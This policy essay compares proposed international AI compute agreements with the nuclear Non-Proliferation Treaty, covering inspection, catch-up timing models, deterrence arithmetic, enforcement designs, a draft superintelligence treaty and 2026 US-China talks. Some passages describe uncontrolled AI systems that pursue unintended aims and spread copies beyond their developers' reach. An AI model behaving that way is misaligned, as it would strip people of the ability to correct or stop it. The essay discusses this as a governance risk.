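The NPT offers a partial precedent for dealing with private companies. South Korea said its scientists had enriched uranium without the government's knowledge, but the IAEA still held the country responsible for failing to report it, because the state had signed the safeguards agreement. An AI agreement could likewise make each government responsible for the data centres on its territory.

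Baker and colleagues propose requiring cloud computing companies and the governments of the countries where they operate to report suspected violations. A report would direct attention to the customer, and failing to report a large violation would make the company or government a suspect itself. The rule would help inspectors meet Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin's condition that the evidence must point more towards one suspect than another. But it could also lead them to blame an honest company or government that a customer had deceived. The danger is greatest if the customer has spread its work over several companies and countries, so that none of them sees enough to become suspicious. The companies would then have to share information about their customers to discover the violation.

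A more serious difficulty is that AI systems can be copied. A finished system consists largely of its weights, the numbers produced by training, which fit in computer files. A state using a system above the limit might have trained it secretly, stolen it from another state, or downloaded it after someone released it. Inspectors in Libya faced a milder version of this uncertainty about origin, because some equipment arrived with particles of enriched uranium already on it. But each centrifuge could be in only one place, and inspectors could trace the parts to particular workshops. Anyone with a copy of the weights can make more copies, and Ansari notes that people can remove or forge the data showing where a model came from. Hatz cites an argument by Sastry and colleagues that released weights have no direct nuclear parallel and could undermine controls on chips.

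A small membership would make it easier to identify the culprit. If only two countries had enough chips to break the limit, one that knew it had complied could suspect the other, but it would still need evidence to convince anyone else.

When the evidence is unclear, Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors first ask for an explanation, then investigate and demand closer monitoring. These steps resemble the IAEA's. Inspectors might then require a temporary shutdown of the data centre, which the IAEA has no power to impose on a nuclear plant. The shutdown would stop a possible violation during the inquiry, and a false alarm would do limited harm because an innocent operator could restart the chips.

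### How much time the others would have

The IAEA aims to detect the theft of bomb material within a month, but governments have reacted much more slowly. North Korea tested a bomb fourteen years after inspectors found discrepancies in its account, and the UN imposed sanctions only after that test. The IAEA's Board took fifteen months to refer its 2025 finding on Iran to the Security Council.

Fifteen months is a long time in AI. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open models, which anyone can download, were about four months behind closed ones. That estimate compares types of product rather than countries, and the companies are all still racing, so it does not show how quickly a secret programme could catch up with a competitor that had stopped.

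Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, explains why catching up with a stationary leader could take longer. A follower makes progress through its own research and by learning from the leader, but it has less left to learn as it gets closer. Let *G* be the gap between them, *a* the amount that the follower's own research closes each month, and *s* the share of the remaining gap that learning from the leader closes each month. If the leader stops, the follower catches up after

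ln(1 + *sG*/*a*) / *s* months.

Suppose the follower is 10 points behind the leader. Each month, its own research closes a quarter of a point, and learning from the leader closes 10 per cent of the remaining gap. At first it gains 1.25 points a month. At that rate it would catch up in eight months, but its progress slows as the gap narrows, so it takes about sixteen.

Gan then uses a more detailed model of two countries that agree to pause AI development, one of them six months ahead. If the follower started cheating when the pause began, it would need 12 months to catch up. Both countries keep adding chips while they comply, so a programme that started later would move faster. Catching up would take 8.6 months if the cheating started a year into the pause and 5.7 months if it started two years in. Inspectors who needed ten months to discover the cheating would be in time if it began at the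 start of the pause, but too late if it began a year later.

Faster cheating also requires more intensive monitoring, which uses more resources. In Gan's example, after about 19 months the necessary monitoring would take more resources than the agreement was worth to the countries. If monitoring took half the resources, they would reach that point after about 32 months. The AI Futures Project, whose scenario supplied some of Gan's figures, has proposed a five-year pause.

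These numbers are illustrations, as Gan acknowledges, and do not predict how long a real agreement would last. But they suggest that an agreement should limit growth in the number of chips as well as their use. Otherwise, breaking the agreement would become easier every month, even if everybody complied.

Gan also assumes that the leader responds to cheating by immediately resuming its own development. This is much quicker than sanctions, but it is collective punishment because it ends the agreement. That may be unavoidable with two members, but in a larger agreement it would release all the members that had kept their promises.

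### Could the others contain one success?

If North Korea still counts as a party, the NPT has 186 members that promised to stay non-nuclear, and one of them built a bomb. The others could tolerate this failure because North Korea can expect devastating retaliation if it uses the weapon, and its bomb did not take away anyone else's means of retaliating.

An AI lead might be different because AI systems can help researchers build better AI systems, so a small lead could grow. In the scenario Gan uses, an unrestrained leader starts with AI that automates the programming involved in building AI and ends with AI that outperforms the best human scientists. The first half of that progress takes about 15 months, and the second half takes only about three. A state that reached the end first might be able to disable its rivals' weapons or defences before they could respond. Nobody has shown that this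 would happen, and the sudden acceleration is an assumption of the model.

Threatening a power after it had won dominance through AI might be useless, so the others would have to stop it beforehand. Hatz describes a proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which the risk that rivals could attack the infrastructure its AI depends on deters each power from seeking dominance. This approach is closer to Israel's destruction of Syria's reactor in 2007 than to the way other states deter North Korea now. It works only if the attackers know which data centres to hit, and a cheater would try hardest to hide those.

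It would be even harder to deter an uncontrolled AI system, one that pursues aims its developers did not intend and that they can no longer stop. Other governments can threaten Kim Jong Un because he presumably wants to survive, but software with copies on many computers might have nothing comparable to lose. A state could build such a system without meaning any harm. Scher and Thiergart point out that the benefits of more capable AI go mainly to its developer, while everyone shares the risk of a catastrophe. A government that thinks the risk is small might therefore go ahead.

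There are good reasons to doubt that one state could keep a decisive lead. Hatz reports that Toby Ord expects important AI ideas to leak, leaving rivals close behind. Ord points to the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, whose secrets Soviet spies obtained despite very tight security. Many scholars also deny that AI competition as a whole is an arms race, because AI is a general-purpose technology and not a particular weapon. A country could lead in one use of it and trail in another.

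In Gan's model, a follower that cheats throughout a 36-month pause passes the leader's frozen position if the leader does nothing. But the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the final stage first, in month 39.6, because its research is much faster. The follower's temporary lead matters only if it can do something decisive before then.

These replies are more convincing about the risk of one state gaining a lead than about the risk of a system escaping control. If rivals can copy a new system within months, no country keeps its advantage for long, but more people also have a system that might escape control. And under an agreement the rivals would have stopped development, so they might be further behind than in an open race. Baker and colleagues accept that no agreement could prevent a given capability forever. They see the purpose of an agreement as giving governments time to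 understand new systems and prepare defences before those systems spread.

Governments would also have to agree that the danger was serious enough to justify the inspections. Several works in Hatz's review contrast AI with nuclear weapons, whose effects everybody could see after Hiroshima. In one of them, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the NPT became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop the weapons from spreading. They think a similar AI agreement is unlikely until the major powers share an understanding of what would make AI competition stable.

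### How the deterrence condition changes

The earlier condition compares *g*, the gain from cheating, with a limit set by the chance of detection *q*, the yearly penalty *c* and the weight δ given to the next year. With δ at 0.9, *q* at 0.5 and *c* at 1, the limit was 4.5.

For AI, *q* may have to mean the chance of detecting the cheater before it succeeds. North Korea still faced sanctions after its first test, but a state with a decisive AI lead might be able to prevent any penalty, which would make *c* zero. Suppose inspectors have a 50 per cent chance of finding a secret programme within 12 months and are equally likely to find it at any time. If the programme needs only 5.7 months, their chance falls to about 28 per cent, and the largest gain the penalty can deter falls from 4.5 to about 2.5.

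The size of *g* depends on how long the lead lasts. If being ahead is worth 1 a year, a four-month lead is worth about 0.3, so the weaker penalty would still deter a state from seeking it. A permanent lead would be worth 10, and neither penalty would be enough. Whether ordinary penalties could work therefore depends largely on whether rivals could copy or contest the advantage, which is disputed. The risk of losing control of the system should also reduce *g*, but only if the cheater's leaders believe in that risk.

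The condition also leaves out the harm to everybody else. Suppose that each of twenty countries had a 1 per cent chance of successfully breaking an AI agreement within ten years. The chance of at least one success would be 18 per cent. That would be a good record for a nuclear treaty, but the risk would be far too high if a single success could cause a disaster that nobody could contain.

Monitoring that is good enough to deter a rational government may still fail against one that miscalculates. At the lowest level of monitoring that would deter cheating at the start of Gan's pause, a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 per cent of the time. Reducing this to 10 per cent would take about six times as much monitoring, which is more than three times the maximum the countries in the example would accept. Even at that maximum, about half of secret attempts would succeed.

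## Who would punish a breach of an AI agreement, and who would stay in it

Even if inspectors caught a state breaking an AI agreement early enough to stop it, some government would have to act on what they found. Under the NPT, the United States usually acted, with or without the other permanent members of the Security Council. The United States and China would probably have to enforce an AI agreement, because most of the leading developers are in those two countries, which also makes them the states best able to cheat.

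The United States and China could jointly stop other countries from building the most advanced AI systems while continuing to build their own, much as the superpowers kept their nuclear weapons and discouraged other countries from acquiring them. They could instead limit each other, or do both in one agreement, but the NPT is a much better precedent for restraining other countries.

| What helped to contain breaches of the NPT | The United States and China restrain others | The United States and China restrain each other |
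|---|---|---|
| A few powerful states willing to punish | Likely, if both want to stop others from catching up | Each would have to punish the other |
| Cheaters much weaker than their punishers | In most cases | No |
| Penalties that left other members bound by their promises | Sanctions or a ban on chip sales could do this | Resuming development would end the agreement |
| Many members with no wish to cheat | Probably fewer, because AI has so many civilian uses | Doubtful, because each wants to lead |

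### Restraining everyone else

Several proposals would have the leading AI powers keep the technology from others. Hatz describes one by O'Keefe, "Chips for Peace", in which a group of states would regulate their own advanced AI, share its benefits widely and deny chips to countries that stayed out. Part of "Superintelligence Strategy" (2025), by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, is a plan to keep dangerous AI from rogue actors while making the United States more competitive.

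The enforcers of an AI agreement would have a weaker motive than the superpowers had to enforce the NPT. In Coe and Vaynman's account, each superpower gained by keeping its allies from getting nuclear weapons, whereas the United States wants other countries to buy its AI. But nuclear exporters also wanted sales, and they still agreed to restrict them after India's nuclear test in 1974.

Critics object that such a club would divide the world into AI haves and have-nots, as the NPT did with nuclear weapons. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, point to the Baruch Plan of 1946, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. But most smaller countries later accepted the NPT's inequality, so this objection matters more if the plan leaves behind China rather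 than Brazil.

A larger problem is that the United States and China would keep racing each other. Hatz reports that, in a model by Stafford and colleagues, competition is particularly dangerous when the competitors are closely matched. If the main risk comes from the most advanced systems, this design restrains the wrong countries.

### Restraining each other

The NPT has done little to restrain the states that enforce it, which have kept their nuclear weapons despite promising in Article VI to pursue negotiations on disarmament. A similar promise by the United States and China to limit their AI would probably do as little to restrain them.

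The superpowers limited their arsenals through separate treaties. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, early American policy aimed to preserve the country's nuclear lead. The main limits came after that lead had largely disappeared, when new weapons on both sides were making deterrence less stable. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 restricted missile defences, and a 1987 treaty banned most intermediate-range missiles. START I, signed in 1991, limited each side to 6,000 deployed warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers.

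If one side broke a two-party treaty, the other could stop complying too, which would end the agreement. The United States left the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of breaking it.

The superpowers could accept that risk because each could count most of the other's missiles by satellite, and because a few hidden missiles would not have protected a cheater from retaliation. Hidden chips are harder to count, and a lead in AI might be harder to reverse.

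Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose deterring attempts at dominance with the threat of sabotage. This needs no treaty, since each power would act in its own defence. But each would have to guess what the other regarded as an attempt at dominance, and a state's only reward for holding back would be not being attacked.

### A draft treaty with two vetoes

The most detailed proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), combines the two designs. It contains a draft treaty to stop anyone from building AI far more capable than humans at every mental task. Scher, Abecassis and their colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation, and think such AI could cause human extinction.

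The proposed AI treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ operations. Runs that use between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Nobody could keep a group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s outside a monitored site. At the speed assumed in the previous section, 16 H100s would take about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations.

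An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would run the agreement by consensus, so either country could block a decision. MIRI's researchers compare the council to the IAEA's Board of Governors, but that Board has 35 members and no vetoes. The council would be more like a UN Security Council with only two members, both permanent.

Suppose American intelligence found signs of a secret data centre in China. China would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain. If the explanation was poor, the United States could request a "challenge inspection", which would require China to open the site within 24 hours. But the council has to approve the inspection by consensus, so China could block it. China could also block a finding that it had broken the treaty, and with it the council's penalties, which include closer monitoring, giving up chips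 and a call for sanctions. The United States could protect itself in the same way, but a country without a seat on the council could not.

Article XII of the draft allows states to act despite a veto. A state with "credible evidence" that anyone is breaking the limits to build superintelligence may take "Protective Actions", including cyberattacks, chip seizures and military strikes. It must keep them proportionate and, except in emergencies, try sanctions and other measures first. It must also announce what would make it stop, and it may not use them as a pretext for changing a government. The other parties promise not to retaliate. The council reviews each action afterwards, though the state that took it could presumably veto any criticism.

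Scher and colleagues cite the June 2025 strikes on Iran as a precedent. But in the NPT cases, governments bombed nuclear plants in states that had no nuclear weapons. Neither China nor the United States is likely to treat an air strike by the other as harmless just because it had signed a clause saying so. Secret sabotage between them is more plausible. The 2026 war, in which the United States and Israel also killed Iran's leader, suggests that a government using force might not keep to the draft's narrow aims.

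The draft also presumes that any unauthorised development above its limits is aimed at superintelligence. Under a similar presumption, the South Korean scientists who enriched a fraction of a gram of uranium would not have received the leniency the IAEA showed them. This strictness makes sense if a single breach could be fatal, but it also makes a false accusation much more dangerous.

### Would an AI version of the IAEA help?

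*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), an earlier draft that borrowed from the NPT, notes that UN Secretary-General António Guterres had expressed support for an AI body similar to the IAEA. Like the IAEA, such a body would probably depend on governments to impose serious penalties.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes controls intended to reduce the need for punishment. It compares them to income tax, which employers can withhold from wages so that the authorities do not have to chase each worker. Licences for buyers, limits on chip production and chips designed not to exceed a set amount of training would make breaches difficult. Governments would seize chips or fine data centres only when these controls failed. The plan is attractive because it relies less on enforcers having the courage to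 punish, but many of the changes to the chips are not ready, and governments would still have to agree to install them.

Some critics reject the nuclear comparison. Hatz lists their main objections: AI has uses throughout the economy, it is digital and hard to detect, private companies lead its development, it changes quickly, and people disagree about how dangerous it is. She replies that nuclear history can be useful even where it shows that a policy would fail for AI. The critics are most persuasive about the difficulty of inspection. They give less reason to think that powerful states could not punish a known cheater. The companies' role would make punishment harder, though, because a government might have to damage its own most valuable firms.

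### Cutting off a cheater's chips

A ban on chip sales to the cheater would be an obvious targeted penalty, and few countries could replace the lost supply. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, and the United States claims the right to control many of them after export. China regards Taiwan as its own territory, which would complicate a treaty, but Scher and colleagues point out that Taiwan already accepts IAEA inspections without belonging to the NPT.

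The United States now uses this power against China. In November 2026 it extended its restrictions to chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that controls exports, wanted to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the rules (BIS 2026). The bureau had previously advised that renting out computing power was not an export, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

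According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that they know will give a Chinese company more computing power than about 750 H100s. At the speed given earlier, that many H100s could reach the MIRI draft's limit in a little over five weeks, so the rule would need a much lower threshold to enforce such an agreement.

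The rule also affects countries that have not broken any promise. Exporters now need licences to send the chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, although Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes an exception for qualifying American companies there. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that the United States could restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion. These measures may close smuggling routes, but they give the five countries little reason to see American controls as a benefit of cooperation.

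China faces these restrictions without having broken any AI treaty, so it would have less to lose by breaking one, just as Iran had less to lose after the United States restored sanctions in 2018. For the restrictions to deter cheating, the United States would have to sell China better chips while it complied and stop if it cheated.

Even that might not give the United States much leverage. It already allows licensed sales of the H200, a second-tier Nvidia chip, but China has ordered few of them. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said China was building its own chips instead, though it was "probably many years behind", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Bessent has an interest in presenting American policy as successful, so his estimate is weak evidence of how fast Chinese substitutes are improving. The small orders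 are more informative, because China would lose little if the United States withdrew chips that China was hardly buying.

An embargo would also take effect slowly, because the cheater would keep the chips it already had. Suppose a country normally increases its stock of chips by half each year and can't make its own. After a year without imports, it would have a third fewer chips than it otherwise would, and after two years 56 per cent fewer. In Gan's model, a secret programme needs only about six to twelve months to catch up.

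China cannot impose the same penalty on the United States, but it could restrict exports of rare earths, metals that many high-tech products need. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek report on the September summit, mentions American worries about rare earth shortages. Each side could therefore hurt the other's economy, but neither could quickly stop a secret project.

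The American government is also divided on chip controls. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the November rule, although it is a Commerce Department rule. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that Bessent had blamed Commerce for not blacklisting a company connected to a smuggling investigation.

### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

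In September 2026, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold talks on AI and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while China called them the "AI Dialogue" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). InfoCom reports that the channel had no start date and that the governments had not explained which incidents it would cover or what they would tell each other.

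VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* quotes Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, on what the channel would need. Each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and then the two governments would have to agree on when to notify each other. One likely reason for notification is an AI system breaking into computers in the other country.

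Before the next summit, held in Shenzhen in November, Bessent expected the two sides to share methods of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Afterwards he said that Trump and Xi had agreed that AI should never launch a major military operation without human involvement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no mention of this in any written statement from the talks. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that the governments have not explained how they would monitor it, either. If one of them broke the promise, the other might not be able to tell.

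All of this is closer to what arms control specialists call confidence-building measures, which reduce danger through openness and contact, and none of it limits how either country trains AI. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* suggests it may be too early for AI arms control and that such measures could prepare for it. Military contacts have also grown. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) describes two rounds of talks in November on crises and unsafe encounters, and says Trump and Xi were due to meet again in December, for the fourth time that year.

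Trump has shown little interest in going further. He opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA, and in September he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. Mint cites a Fox News report in which he said both he and Xi wanted regulations. He may have meant national rules, which would not conflict with his other statements. He has not offered to limit American development in exchange for Chinese limits.

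Some AI companies are more willing to slow down under certain conditions. Dario Amodei, who runs the American company Anthropic, argued in "We Must Pace the Frontier" (2026) that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China allows. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how large that lead would have to be, and nobody had a clear answer. She notes that Chinese models have consistently scored below American ones on tests for the past year, yet Americans keep describing China as catching up. She fears that "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against slowing down.

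Nuclear history supports her view, since the United States accepted limits on its arsenal only after it had lost most of its lead. A bigger American lead could also make an agreement harder for China to accept, because a freeze would preserve that lead. Chris McGuire, a former American official quoted by VOA, thinks China is close enough to believe it can catch up, and that September's modest results may be about the most the U.S.-China relationship can support.

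Any agreement would also have to outlast the leaders who made it. Minval Politika's *Foreign Affairs*, a Russian-language summary of an article in the American magazine of that name, reports that many Chinese experts expect hostility to return when Trump leaves office, if not before. That prospect would weaken deterrence. If the agreement has a one-in-four chance each year of ending for political reasons, the effective δ in the earlier formula falls from 0.9 to about 0.68, and the largest gain the penalty can deter falls from 4.5 to about 1.

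### What the other members would gain

Almost every country has a use for AI, whereas most NPT members had no use for a bomb, so an AI agreement would have to leave its members with enough of the technology to make staying worthwhile. Under the MIRI draft, only members could own large groups of AI chips, and they could keep using existing systems. The agreement's technical body could also exempt things like medical technology and self-driving cars from the training limits.

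This is similar to the NPT's promise of civilian nuclear energy, but a country that stayed out would lose less. It would lose access to new chips but not to AI itself, because developers have already released many powerful models, and Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can stop people from using them. Members would also be giving up future systems that might be worth far more to them than a power station. In Verdier's terms, the reward and the threatened penalty together would have to grow with that temptation.

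Security guarantees like those protecting South Korea and Japan would work differently in the two designs. If the United States and China kept the most advanced AI, they could promise to protect members from attacks that used it. If they had stopped development too, they could offer less protection, but the threat to members would also be smaller.

A norm against building superintelligence might restrain some governments even without rewards. Scher and colleagues cite a statement from late 2025, signed by tens of thousands of people, that calls for a ban until scientists broadly agree that building it would be safe and the public supports it. In November 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, who co-wrote "Superintelligence Strategy" with two others, warned that humanity could lose control of superintelligent systems. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, responded by calling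 for a pause and a ban.

So far, the movement to restrain AI consists of citizens, researchers and a few politicians. The American government rejects the idea, and AI companies' support for slowing down depends on what China does. For a norm to work, a government would have to hold back even when it suspected that a rival had not, and without a disaster like Hiroshima to show everyone the danger.

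Smaller countries might also resent having so little say. In the MIRI draft, the United States and China alone could amend the agreement for everyone, while the others could only recommend changes and attend a conference every three years. The NPT's non-nuclear members at least had a say in the 1995 decision to extend it.

Leaving the AI agreement would be much harder than leaving the NPT. A state would have to give twelve months' notice instead of three, and in that time hand over or disable its large groups of chips and the equipment to make more. If it later tried to build superintelligence, other states could still attack its data centres. These terms would prevent a departure like North Korea's if anybody could enforce them, but they might also deter governments from joining.
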